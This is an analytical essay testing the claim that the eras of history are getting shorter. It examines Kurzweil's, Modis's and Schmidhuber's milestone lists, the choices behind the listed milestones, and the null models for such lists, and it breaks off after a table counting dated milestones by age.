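# Are the eras of human history really getting shorter? The charge of arbitrariness and how to test it

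## What does it mean to say that history's eras are getting shorter, and what is the objection?

People who write about the whole of the past, from the first cells to the present day, usually divide it into eras. Each era begins with an event they regard as a turning point, or milestone, and lasts until the next one. On many lists of milestones, the eras get shorter towards the present, from billions of years for early life to decades or less for recent technology. Some authors accept era compression, the claim that this shrinking is a fact about history itself, which has been accelerating since long before there were humans.

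Its best-known defender is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) says that the first steps of life took billions of years, and that each major change during the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, took tens of millions. By his account, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and the first technologies, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands. He says a "paradigm shift" (a fundamental change of method) took only a century or two by the year 1000, and a few years by 2001. He attributes the acceleration to feedback, because evolution builds each stage with the products of the one before, so each stage goes faster. He thinks the process leads to the Singularity, a time when technology changes too quickly for unaided people to follow. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*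 (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which an AI will do everything a human can, and he puts the Singularity at 2045.

### Kurzweil's chart

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), presents the claim in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each dot is a milestone or a small group of them, such as life, the Cambrian explosion, primates, agriculture, writing and the wheel, the industrial revolution, or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The origin of life therefore has large values on both axes, with two billion years between it and complex cells, while the personal computer has small values on both, with fourteen years between it and the World Wide Web.

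Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications, and the step from 10 to 100 years is as long as the step from 100 million years to a billion. On ordinary axes the chart would be unreadable. If an ordinary axis were one metre long and reached back four billion years, the last 5,000 years would fit into about a thousandth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis that runs from ten billion years ago to ten years ago, they fill about 30 per cent of the length.

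If milestones had arrived at a steady pace, say one every ten million years, all the dots would lie at the same height. Kurzweil's dots fall along a roughly straight, sloping line. When the age of a milestone drops by a factor of ten, the gap after it also drops by about a factor of ten. He reads the line as "continual acceleration", with biological evolution passing smoothly into technology, and says it "does not depend on my particular selection of events".

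The book's website lists sources for the chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, ranging from papers on early fossils to the Computer History Museum's timeline. Sources like these can establish when an event happened, but not whether it belongs on the chart, which is what the dispute is about.

Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, noticed that the dots on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to his own day and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot be extended. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, repeated this and said the graphs were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past. This is a sensible retreat, although the chart has "countdown" in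 its title, which suggests a forecast. The objection attacks the remaining claim about the past.

### Why shrinking gaps point to a date

An invented example shows what steadily shrinking gaps imply. Its milestones are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years apart, with the first at year 0.

| Milestone | Year | Gap to the next | Years left until 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
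| 3 | 1200 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 1400 | 100 | 200 |

The fifth milestone falls in 1500. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones are 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and infinitely many milestones would fall before 1600. That year is the convergence date, at which the gaps would shrink to zero. Many writers call such a date the singularity.

Dates can converge even if the gaps between them don't halve exactly. A passage on the evolution of species in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) treats the general case, in which each gap is g times as long as the one after it. If g is greater than 1, the events speed up towards a critical date. If g is exactly 1 they are periodic, and if it is less than 1 they slow down. When g is above 1, the gaps add up to a finite total, which is the first gap multiplied by g/(g − 1). If g is only 1.1 and the first gap is 800 years, the critical date falls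 8,800 years after the first event. The same passage reports acceleration in some lineages and deceleration in others, among them the echinoderms (the group that includes starfish and sea urchins), so a series of evolutionary dates need not show acceleration.

In the example, the pace doubles with each milestone, so it grows exponentially with the number of milestones. It grows faster than exponentially over time, because the first doubling took 800 years, the second 400 and the third 200. Exponential growth would keep the same doubling time and never reach infinity. The last two columns of the table show that every gap is half of the time left, so the pace (one divided by the gap) equals 2/(1600 − t), where t is the year. Growth is called hyperbolic when the pace rises this way, in proportion to one over the time left to a fixed date.

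Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same result with calculus. Let M be the number of milestones so far and ρ the rate at which new ones arrive. They suppose that innovations come from combinations of what already exists, which makes the rate grow exponentially with M, as ρ = ν·exp(βM), where ν and β are constants. Each milestone then raises the rate by a fixed proportion. Since milestones arrive at the rate ρ, the rate grows at a speed proportional to its own square, dρ/dt = βρ². The solution is ρ = 1/(β(t* − t)), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the date t*. Bellina and colleagues warn against taking that infinity literally, because it comes from treating time and milestones as continuous. In the step-by-step version of their model, the rate never becomes infinite in finite time.

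Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found this shape in the data behind one of Kurzweil's charts. He could not reconstruct the dates in the "Countdown" chart in enough detail, so he used a companion chart of 28 canonical milestones, whose dates the physicist Theodore Modis derived in 2002 by pooling thirteen lists. The best-fitting formula was 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year, which has the same form as the invented example and almost the same numerator. The formula gives about one milestone a century around 1829, and one in a thousand years around the year 29. Korotayev complains, with reason, that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential throughout.

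Exponential growth is easily confused with growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress (at the rate of 2000) in the next fourteen years, and as much again in another seven. Continuing the series as 14, 7, 3.5 and so on gives a total of 28 years and an end date of 2028. But if the rate really doubles every decade, the steps are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. Kurzweil himself insists that the growth rates stay finite, which is right for an exponential. The spacing of the canonical milestones, taken at face value, follows a different curve.

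### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had watched Kurzweil present a series of such curves as a countdown at an event in Atlanta. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find". To show how easily this can happen, he built a curve that went the other way. It ran from Sputnik through the Apollo programme and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and made space exploration appear to be winding down for good. Lanier did not believe in that trend, but he argued that he had constructed it in essentially the same way as Kurzweil had constructed his.

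Lanier's second example is a stronger objection because it produces an acceleration. He listed 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. He argued that plotting their dates shows moral concern widening exponentially toward a singularity in about 1969, but no singularity occurred.

He also had separate complaints. He used the example of dinosaurs, which grew larger and larger in an arms race and then died out, to illustrate that a real trend can stop. That is an argument against forecasting, and it assumes that the trend existed. He also disliked seeing the Cambrian explosion and modern gadgets on one curve "as if these were all of a kind", which is an objection to the chart's meaning more than to the choice of points.

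Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that the trends become clearer as one adds points, and asked whether Lanier imagined that some calculating device from about 1901 had better price-performance than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can work out how much calculation a machine does for a given sum, and a forgotten machine's price and speed determine where it belongs on the graph. The answer does not carry over to eras, because we cannot measure whether the alphabet opened an era or merely improved an existing one, and adding a milestone to a list changes the gaps on either side of it.

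### The separate charges

"Arbitrary" covers several accusations, and they need different evidence.

The simplest objection is that whoever makes the list can draw the boundaries anywhere. Kurzweil's chart has a single dot for the telephone, electricity and radio, and another for printing and the experimental method. Splitting such a dot shortens the gaps around it, and merging two dots lengthens them. The spacing of the dots measures the pace of change only if all the milestones on a list matter about equally, a premise called the equal-importance assumption. Anyone who accepts it has to hold that the step to complex cells and the step to the World Wide Web are comparable in size.

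Kurzweil's main defence is a chart that pools fifteen lists, but it is open to the objection that list-makers who read the same textbooks are not independent sources.

Another objection, which Kevin Kelly makes in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, is that the double logarithmic plot has the growth "built into the graph's axis". The suspicion is understandable. If a milestone happened 100 years ago and the next has already happened, the gap between them can't be longer than 100 years, whereas the gap after a billion-year-old milestone can be anything up to a billion years.

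Lost evidence would mislead even a list-maker with no preferences. Only part of the past has left traces, and if older events have left fewer, then even a careful list of everything known will look sparse in the earliest periods.

The remaining charge concerns the vantage date, the year from which the list-maker looks back. Kelly suggests that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, he would have found a singularity about to happen that year. If Kelly is right, the convergence date depends more on when someone drew the chart than on history.

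Refuting one of these charges would not refute the others. Proof that Kurzweil chose his data points in good faith would remove the suspicion that he picked them to fit his conclusion, but it would not answer the objections about the arithmetic and the missing evidence.

### Selection effects and null models

The charges all involve a selection effect, a pattern that comes from which events people recorded or chose rather than from how often events happened. For example, a river might flood a town about once a decade, and fires might have destroyed most of the town's older parish registers. A historian who counts the floods in the surviving registers would then find more and more of them towards the present, although the river floods no more often than before. Every recorded flood is real and every date may be correct, but the historian would be wrong to treat the count of records as a count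 of floods. This kind of selection effect, in which part of the evidence has perished, is called survivorship.

Testing whether a selection effect could account for a pattern requires a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the claimed effect were absent. Someone who suspects a coin is biased because it gave 60 heads in 100 throws compares that result with what a fair coin would give. Choosing a null model for eras is harder, and the result depends heavily on the choice. The obvious candidate is a model in which milestones are equally likely in any year since life began. Kurzweil's list would fit that model badly, but so would almost any list written by people who know and care more about recent centuries than about the Precambrian.

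A fairer null model includes the habits of the people who make the lists. Suppose that authors divide the past more finely the closer it is to them, so that each doubling of age contains the same number of milestones, with as many between 100 and 200 years ago as between 200 and 400, or between one and two billion. The dates are then log-uniform, and the gaps between them shrink towards the present whatever the true pace of history was. A real list is evidence of acceleration only if it has some feature that this model cannot reproduce.

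If it does not differ, that would not show that history kept a steady pace. A chart that would look the same whether or not history had accelerated is not evidence either way, so anyone who already thought acceleration likely can still think so on other grounds. Lanier, who doubted the curves, wrote that "there are exponential phenomena at work, of course", but thought them local and bounded. Bellina and colleagues also fit their models to other evidence, world population and economic output, both of which have grown faster than exponentially over long periods. Estimates of ancient populations have their own problems, but making them does not require deciding what counts as an era.

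## How much freedom does the list-maker have in drawing the eras?

Before measuring any gaps, the list-maker has to decide what counts as a milestone, how finely to divide the past, which events to group under one date, whose history to follow, and where to begin and stop. Every list requires these choices, so making them isn't cheating. The charge of arbitrariness depends on how much of the shrinking would remain if someone else chose differently.

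Theodore Modis, who compiled the canonical milestones in 2002, has since made a list restricted to human beings, which is short enough to try this on. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists fourteen milestones with their ages in years before 2000. Subtracting each age from the one above it gives the gaps in the last column.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) |
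|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | Earliest burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 |
| 5 | First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 4,620 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 |
| 7 | Classical thought: Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,536 | 1,121 |
| 8 | Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 |
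| 9 | Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 487 | 287 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, telephone, radio, car, plane | 97 | 46 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 (the year 2023) | not yet known |

Every gap is shorter than the one before it, apart from two equal gaps of 46 years in the twentieth century. On average, each gap is about 2.2 times as long as the next.

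### The choices one by one

Choosing milestones is partly a matter of taste. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that people a thousand years from now will. Adding Facebook's launch in 2004 would have split the last gap, of 28 years, into gaps of 9 and 19 years. The 2026 table does include social media, but as part of the entry for AI, so it doesn't change any gap.

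The transistor is a harder case. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes the history of computing as a series of breakthroughs, each coming roughly twice as fast as the last. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer from the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled machines from 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web from 1990. Adding the transistor in the late 1940s would break this pattern, and Schmidhuber treats it as predictable progress in switching speed. Modis lists it in the same entry as nuclear energy and DNA.

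The list-maker is just as free to choose how finely to divide history. Big history, the field that studies everything since the Big Bang as a single story, has no agreed number of periods. Robert Aunger, in a special issue of the Journal of Big History (2024), notes that the historian David Christian originally had eight, while others have 12, 19 or 28. The ratio between successive eras also varies. One contributor to the issue uses about 4.67, a constant from the mathematics of chaos, and another about 15. David LePoire (2015), in *Interpreting "big history" as complex adaptive system dynamics*, suggests a ratio of 1,000, with life starting about 5 billion years ago, the evolution of brains about 5 million years ago and technological civilisation about 5,000 years ago.

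These ratios could all describe one trend at different resolutions. If each gap in a list is half as long as the one before, the ratio between successive gaps is 2. Keeping only every second milestone raises the ratio to 4, and keeping every tenth raises it to 1,024. A coarser list therefore still shows eras getting shorter, but because the ratio depends on how many milestones the list-maker keeps, it is hard to take any particular ratio seriously as a law of nature.

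Bundling events gives the list-maker more freedom. Modis built his dates from 128 events. They came from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list Modis wrote with a colleague, 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited, and a few suggestions from other scientists. He sorted the events into time bins that are wider for older events, looked for clusters, and used the average date of each cluster as a milestone. The First and Second World Wars, which began 25 years apart, ended up in different clusters, while writing and the laws of Hammurabi, about 1,500 years apart, ended up in the same one.

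Modis checked how much the averaging mattered by repeating the exercise with only the 56 events that his sources mentioned at least twice. The date for the wheel and writing moved from 4,649 to 5,450 years before 2000, and the date for rock art from 46,250 to 40,000. The overall pattern hardly changed, and his forecast for the next milestone moved only from 2052 to 2050. This is reassuring about the averages, but both versions draw on the same pool of events and use the same kind of bins, and Modis himself says that the events with several mentions already dominated the full set.

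Splitting up a recent entry has a larger effect. His twelfth cluster, centred on 1949, includes nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik. Counted separately, with nuclear energy dated from the first atomic bombs, they fall in 1945, 1947, 1953 and 1957. The gaps are then 2, 6 and 4 years, followed by 38 years until the internet, so on that list the pace of history slowed sharply after Sputnik.

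The choice of whose history to follow can move a milestone by centuries. Modis dates zero and decimals to about AD 585, while Schmidhuber places the origin of zero in India in a group of events dated around 520 BC. The difference of some 1,100 years is as long as the whole era Modis puts between classical thought and the number system. Schmidhuber also lists printing twice, for China around AD 760 and for Europe around 1400, while Modis lists it once, in the Renaissance. If Modis made printing itself the milestone and used the Chinese date, the gaps before and after it would be 175 and 1,040 years instead of 928 and 287.

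Finally, the list-maker chooses where to begin and stop. Modis counts AI from 2023 because he dates a milestone by when society began to feel its effects, although his entries for burial and rock art explicitly use the earliest known examples. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) dates the beginnings of AI to 1931, when Kurt Gödel published his work on the limits of formal proof. The name dates from 1956. Without AI, the table would end in two equal gaps, followed by an unfinished internet era that had lasted 31 years by 2026.

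The starting point matters even more. Modis's 2002 list began with the Big Bang, and he now begins with fire, mainly because the early milestones barely affect the curve he fits. But according to Aunger's survey, both he and LePoire find that the gaps grew longer during the cosmological period and began to shrink only later. Era compression is therefore at most a claim about the Earth and its inhabitants. Anyone proposing it as a law for the whole universe has to explain why the gaps lengthened for the first several billion years.

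### The equal-importance assumption

Modis wants to use the gaps to measure how much complexity each milestone added to human society. He defines the importance of a milestone by a formula:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

A milestone is therefore more important if it added more complexity and if a longer period of stability followed it. Modis then assumes that all fourteen milestones are about equally important. If I is that common importance and ΔT is the time from a milestone to the next one, the complexity the milestone added is ΔC = I/ΔT.

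With I set to 1, fire added 1/400,000, or 0.0000025 units of complexity, and the internet and genome sequencing added 1/28, or about 0.036. The second figure is some 14,000 times the first because 400,000 divided by 28 is about 14,000. When importance is constant, complexity is just 1 divided by the gap, so a rise in complexity is the same thing as a shrinking of the gaps and can't serve as evidence that the shrinking is real.

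Modis's own revision illustrates the problem. He had expected the next milestone around 2033, but then decided that AI had arrived in 2023. That shortened the gap after the internet milestone of 1995 from 38 years to 28. As Modis notes, the formula therefore raised the complexity added in 1995 by more than a third, although nothing about the internet of 1995 had changed.

One can instead assume that every milestone added the same amount of complexity, in which case fire was 14,000 times as important as the internet. The dates fit this assumption equally well. Choosing between the two assumptions would require measuring complexity without using the dates, and Modis accepts that there is no universal definition of complexity or direct way to measure it. Nick Nielsen makes the same point about the whole field in the Journal of Big History. He adds that looking for a single scale may be a mistake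 if each threshold brings a different kind of complexity.

The formula for importance is also a choice. Modis calls it intuitively obvious that a milestone's importance grows with the length of the stability that follows. But one could equally argue that a milestone is more important if it quickly leads to the next one, as people often say of printing. Importance would then be the complexity added divided by the duration. If all milestones are still assumed to be equally important, the complexity added would fall by a factor of 14,000 from fire to the internet.

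Modis's definition is a strong assumption. If each milestone counts as one equal step, the pace of change rose 14,000-fold between the era of fire and that of the internet. In Modis's scheme the later steps are also bigger, in inverse proportion to the gap between milestones, so the complexity added per year rises by the square of 14,000, or about 200 million-fold.

Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the complexity values and concludes that they are peaking about now. He predicts later milestones around 2050, 2085 and 2142, but no singularity. The curve fits very closely (R² = 0.98), but it is fitted to the inverted gaps, plotted against each milestone's number on the list. Splitting one entry into three would change the gaps and move every later milestone two places to the right.

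He defends treating the milestones as equally important by saying that he chose each one because it was transformative enough to reshape human development. In his view this makes them "broadly comparable in civilizational weight even if not identical in scale". He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences for their opinions. Two laureates and two other scientists saw the list, tacitly approved it by his account, and each suggested one or two additions.

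This defence shows that the milestones all pass a high threshold, but not that they are about equal. Everyone on a list of billionaires has at least a billion, yet the richest have hundreds of times as much as those at the bottom. The scientists' replies don't show that the milestones are equal either. Modis reports that they proposed additions, which is a check for omissions, but he doesn't report asking them whether burial of the dead and the internet were of the same size.

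### Schmidhuber's powers of two

Schmidhuber's longer list shows how these freedoms can work together. He takes 2040 as the point at which history seems to converge and 80 years as a human lifetime. He then counts back from 2040 by half a lifetime, one lifetime, two, four and so on up to 512, and finds a major development near each date. He allows an error of "not much more than 10 percent". The windows below assume an error of exactly 10 per cent of the distance from 2040.

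| Years before 2040 | Date | Window | Some of the developments he lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 38,900 BC | 43,000–34,800 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 20,480 | 18,400 BC | 20,500–16,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 10,240 | 8200 BC | 9200–7200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 5,120 | 3080 BC | 3590–2570 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 2,560 | 520 BC | 780–260 BC | Greek democracy and science, the zero |
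| 1,280 | AD 760 | 632–888 | Printing in China, Islamic science |
| 640 | 1400 | 1336–1464 | Mongol Empire, European printing, Reformation |
| 320 | 1720 | 1688–1752 | Enlightenment, steam engines, flying machines |
| 160 | 1880 | 1864–1896 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 80 | 1960 | 1952–1968 | Spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 40 | 2000 | 1996–2004 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

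This is less impressive than it first looks, because although a rule fixes the dates, he has plenty of freedom in choosing the events. Each slot holds several events, and for the one at 1400 he names at least seven, including the Mongol Empire, gunpowder, the Renaissance and the start of the Scientific Revolution.

Such a list is easy to fill, even with dates placed at random. Each slot is twice as far from 2040 as the next. On a logarithmic scale, the window from 0.9 to 1.1 times a slot's distance covers log(1.1/0.9)/log 2, or 0.29, of the space from one slot to the next. A date placed at random on that scale therefore has a 29 per cent chance of landing inside a window and a 71 per cent chance of missing. With five independent candidates per slot, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.71⁵, or 82 per cent. With ten, it is 97 per cent.

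The chance of filling all eleven slots is about 11 per cent with five candidates each and 69 per cent with ten. These figures assume that he keeps to his tolerance, but some of his events fall outside it. Examples are the Reformation, which began in 1517, the first balloon flights in 1783, and the World Wide Web, which he dates to 1990, 50 years before 2040 instead of the 40 his list requires. If an error of 20 per cent is acceptable, a random date fits 58 per cent of the time, and five candidates per slot give an 87 per cent chance of filling the whole list.

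So the match with powers of two is not evidence of a hidden rhythm. Log-uniform dates already cluster towards the present, so a list-maker with many events to choose from will find the halving pattern whether or not history contains it.

The second version of the list supports this reading. Schmidhuber kept all the dates and changed some of the contents. He added nuclear deterrence to the slot at 1960 and the dismantling of weapons after the Cold War to the one at 2000. He also added a slot at 2030, where the first version had stopped at 2020.

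To his credit, Schmidhuber himself raises the suspicion that he may be picking out patterns that suit his wishes. He tells readers that he was born in 1963, can't expect to live long past 2040, and would very much like to see the convergence. He also suggests that the whole effect might come from the way people remember the past.

### How far the charge of arbitrariness reaches

A list-maker can't get just any result. Suppose a critic who thinks that people overrate recent inventions merges everything in Modis's table after the industrial revolution into a single era. The gaps before it still fall from 400,000 years to 287, and the merged era, which began in 1800, had lasted 226 years by 2026. Keeping only the odd-numbered milestones doesn't remove the pattern either, as it leaves gaps of 600,000, 89,930, 7,534, 2,049, 390 and 92 years.

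The critic could instead add old milestones, but at one per 226 years, the time since the domestication of fire would need about 3,100 of them. About 1,770 would have to fall between the domestication of fire and the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, each as important as the industrial revolution. The record of so remote a time may be missing many events, but no list-maker has left out 1,770 known events of that importance.

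The remaining option is to stop counting milestones and argue that the older ones were more important. The pace would then have been constant if mastering fire mattered about 1,770 times as much as the industrial revolution and everything since. Nobody has a scale of importance that could refute this, but the ratio seems implausibly large. Its size also means that Modis doesn't need his milestones to be equally important. The long trend would remain even if their importance varied by a factor of ten or a hundred.

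The charge of arbitrariness is therefore strong against specific claims such as a constant ratio between eras, a speed-up within the last century, or a date calculated from either. It does little to weaken the broad observation that known turning points are much denser in recent centuries than in the Stone Age. That density could still come from a habit of dividing the recent past more finely, and rearranging the same milestones can't rule this out.

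### Are there principled criteria for era boundaries?

A rule that fixed the boundaries before anyone looked at the gaps between them would remove this freedom, but historians no longer expect to find such a rule in the past itself. Shaw (2023), in *Periodization*, describes how they moved from treating periods as real structures, for instance in a divine plan, to treating them as tools that historians invent to make the past intelligible. Such tools are good enough for organising a textbook, but they are a problem for measuring acceleration because the length of an invented era may reflect little more than its inventor's interests.

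In big history, Christian's approach uses thresholds, which the teaching site OER Project, in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity*, describes as moments when previously unknown phenomena emerge and "everything changes forever". This description fits the origin of life well enough, but it doesn't settle whether the transistor or Facebook qualifies. Fred Spier (2022), in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, argues that the idea has important flaws and that the field should abandon it as its main organising principle. Ken Solis and David LePoire found his objection surprising. In *Review and Analysis of Big History Periodization Approaches*, they defend dividing big history into periods as worthwhile, and would prefer a working group of the International Big History Association to do it.

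Energy offers a more measurable criterion. Spier's *Complexity in Big History* (2011) proposed a scheme based on the energy flows that complexity needs to emerge, within favourable boundaries he calls "Goldilocks Circumstances". The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows each second through a gram of matter. This measure could remove the circularity in Modis's formula, because one can estimate an energy flow without knowing when the next milestone came. But it varies continuously, so the list-maker still has to decide how large an increase marks a new era. Aunger also notes that other authors dispute whether it rises at every transition.

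Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history*, tries to supply the missing boundary. He defines a major transition as the passage from one steady state of energy flow to another. In his later account, a new way of capturing energy comes first, then a new structure, then new controls that keep the structure stable. LePoire instead expects an innovation in handling information to come first. Researchers could test these claims against each other. Neither claim depends on how long an era should last, and a fair test of era compression needs that independence.

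Other criteria are circular. Aunger's survey mentions periods that authors identified by how well they fit a mathematical pattern in time. LePoire (2023), in *Synthesizing Historical Research Leads to a Simple, Compatible, and Extensible Big History Framework and Periodization*, says one merit of his framework is that it immediately expresses acceleration. That may be a good reason to teach with it, but people who choose a division of history because it displays acceleration can't then use it to show that history accelerated.

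Aunger compared seven approaches, including his own, by how few assumptions they need, how testable they are, how well they agree with neighbouring sciences, and whether they identify a natural unit. He found no best approach and no accepted sequence of periods. He left out what he calls the "curve-fitting school", which includes Kurzweil and Modis, because he thinks it offers no explicit account of either the trend or the periods. The best-known lists behind era compression therefore come with the least explanation of why their boundaries belong where they do.

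Aunger found eleven transitions that at least three of the seven approaches share: atomic particles, stars, planets, complex chemicals, life, complex cells, multicellular organisms, social groups, language or culture, agriculture, and modern civilisation. With ordinary textbook dates, the gaps between transitions broadly shrink from the origin of life onwards, going from billions of years to thousands. Aunger warns that this overlap between approaches is not a scientific basis for choosing the events. The list also cannot show whether eras have kept shrinking since the industrial revolution, because its last entry is modern civilisation.

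## Do lists drawn up by different people settle the matter?

To answer the suspicion that he picked his milestones to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists on one chart, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The axes are the same as in his "Countdown" chart, and the pooled points fall in one sloping band. Most of the authors had no theory of acceleration to defend. One author's unusual choices might produce shrinking gaps by accident, but such quirks ought to cancel out across fifteen lists.

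The lists can settle the matter only if they are fifteen separate judgements about which events mattered most. Kurzweil took the data from two articles by Modis, who has explained how he put the data together.

### Where the fifteen lists came from

Modis faced the charge of arbitrariness himself when critics objected that his first 20 milestones, which came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, could be biased. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) therefore pooled thirteen lists, twelve by other people and one of his own. The sources include a *Scientific American* article on the early universe, the proceedings of a symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, several works on human origins, a biochemist's web page, and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied privately. Modis gives the total as 302 dates, but the lists in his appendix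 contain only 283.

Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. The others had different aims, such as putting events into a time perspective. Modis argues that they answered the same question anyway when they decided what to include. This is only partly right, because some entries were included for other reasons. One of the works on human origins lists the Samburu maxilla, a fossil upper jaw, and Sagan's list includes volcanism on Mars. A specialist has good reasons to mention these, but they are hardly turning points comparable to the origin of life.

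In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) is much franker about the data. He had looked for independent sources but "did not succeed very well". Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and his own list consisted of guesses. By then he had the other twelve lists, which strongly influenced both the dates and the guesses. One source was a biology professor's class assignment that had since disappeared from the internet.

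Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the set of canonical milestones, which is an average of thirteen of the others. Counting it as a further source is a mistake, because an average can't confirm the lists that went into it. Without it and Modis's own list, thirteen remain. Two of those come from the same volume of symposium proceedings, and a third is Boyer's, with Modis's dates. Modis was writing as an opponent of the singularity, but he was also criticizing his own work, which makes his account more credible.

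### What the lists show one at a time

Most of the lists have few dates from the period when the eras are supposed to have become very short. Of the twelve outside lists in Modis's appendix, only five have any date in the last 10,000 years other than the present. Together they have 20 such dates, ten of them Sagan's. Only Sagan and Modis cover the twentieth century, and Sagan gives it a single entry. The canonical milestones for 1950 and 1995 are therefore based on Modis's list alone.

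Sagan fitted the history of the universe into one calendar year, so a day on his list stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475. Between 570 million and 41 million years ago, the list has thirteen consecutive gaps of 38 to 50 million years, or about a day each. Over the last 4,800 years, it has ten gaps of 400 or 500 years, or about a second each. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be following the calendar more than the events. Sagan's is the only outside list with its own dates from the Big Bang to the present, and it shows no shortening during recorded history. But it isn't evidence of a steady pace either, because the calendar imposed the spacing.

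Other lists also lack the expected slope for long stretches. The general table from the UCLA symposium has six gaps of about 100 million years each between the first animals and the first humans. Modis adapted a list of fourteen human ancestors and relatives from a book by Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar. Its first and last gaps are both 200,000 years, and the later gaps are on average slightly longer than the earlier ones.

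Most of the remaining lists have much shorter gaps at the end than at the beginning. But part of the slope on the pooled chart comes from combining lists by specialists who work on different timescales. Palaeontologists often work in steps of tens of millions of years, researchers of human origins in hundreds of thousands, and historians in centuries. Even if each described a steady pace within their own period, the combined chart would still slope. Modis also says that lists covering restricted periods gave the milestones uneven weights, because each specialist concentrated on one discipline.

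The thirteen lists agree closely on Modis's graph, partly because he scaled them so that each contributed the same total complexity over the same period. The scaling makes each entry count for less on a list with more entries, which is reasonable if all the entries on a list matter equally. But it also makes the lists look more alike than they are.

### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Modis turned the pooled dates into the canonical milestones by sorting them into time buckets, much as he later did for his 2026 list. The buckets widen logarithmically into the past. He chose them so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and he dated a milestone by the cluster's peak.

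Such buckets can make a steady pace look like acceleration. Suppose that something important happened every ten years for the last 1,600 years. If we sort the events into buckets running from 100 to 200 years ago, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and 800 to 1,600, and replace each bucket's events with a single milestone at their average date, the milestones fall about 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 years ago. The gaps between them halve towards the present, although the pace never changed. The number of events in each bucket, about 10, 20, 40 and 80, would show that the pace was steady, but those counts are lost when each bucket becomes one milestone.

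Modis argues that the clusters were already in the data. He says the right buckets became obvious after he had plotted the dates on several ordinary graphs. But he chose the buckets after looking at the data, and he reports no test of whether randomly scattered dates would also have seemed to cluster. The resulting canonical milestones are very regularly spaced. Each is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, except at the last step, from 50 years ago to 5.

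But the buckets can't be the whole explanation. The table below counts the dates in Modis's appendix by age, without grouping them into clusters. It leaves out dates of ten billion years or more and those less than ten years old.

| Years ago | All thirteen lists | Three lists on human origins | Modis's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 billion | 69 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 million–1 billion | 62 | 0 | 2 |
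| 10–100 million | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| 1–10 million | 50 | 32 | 3 |
| 100,000–1 million | 19 | 12 | 2 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 100–1,000 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10–100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

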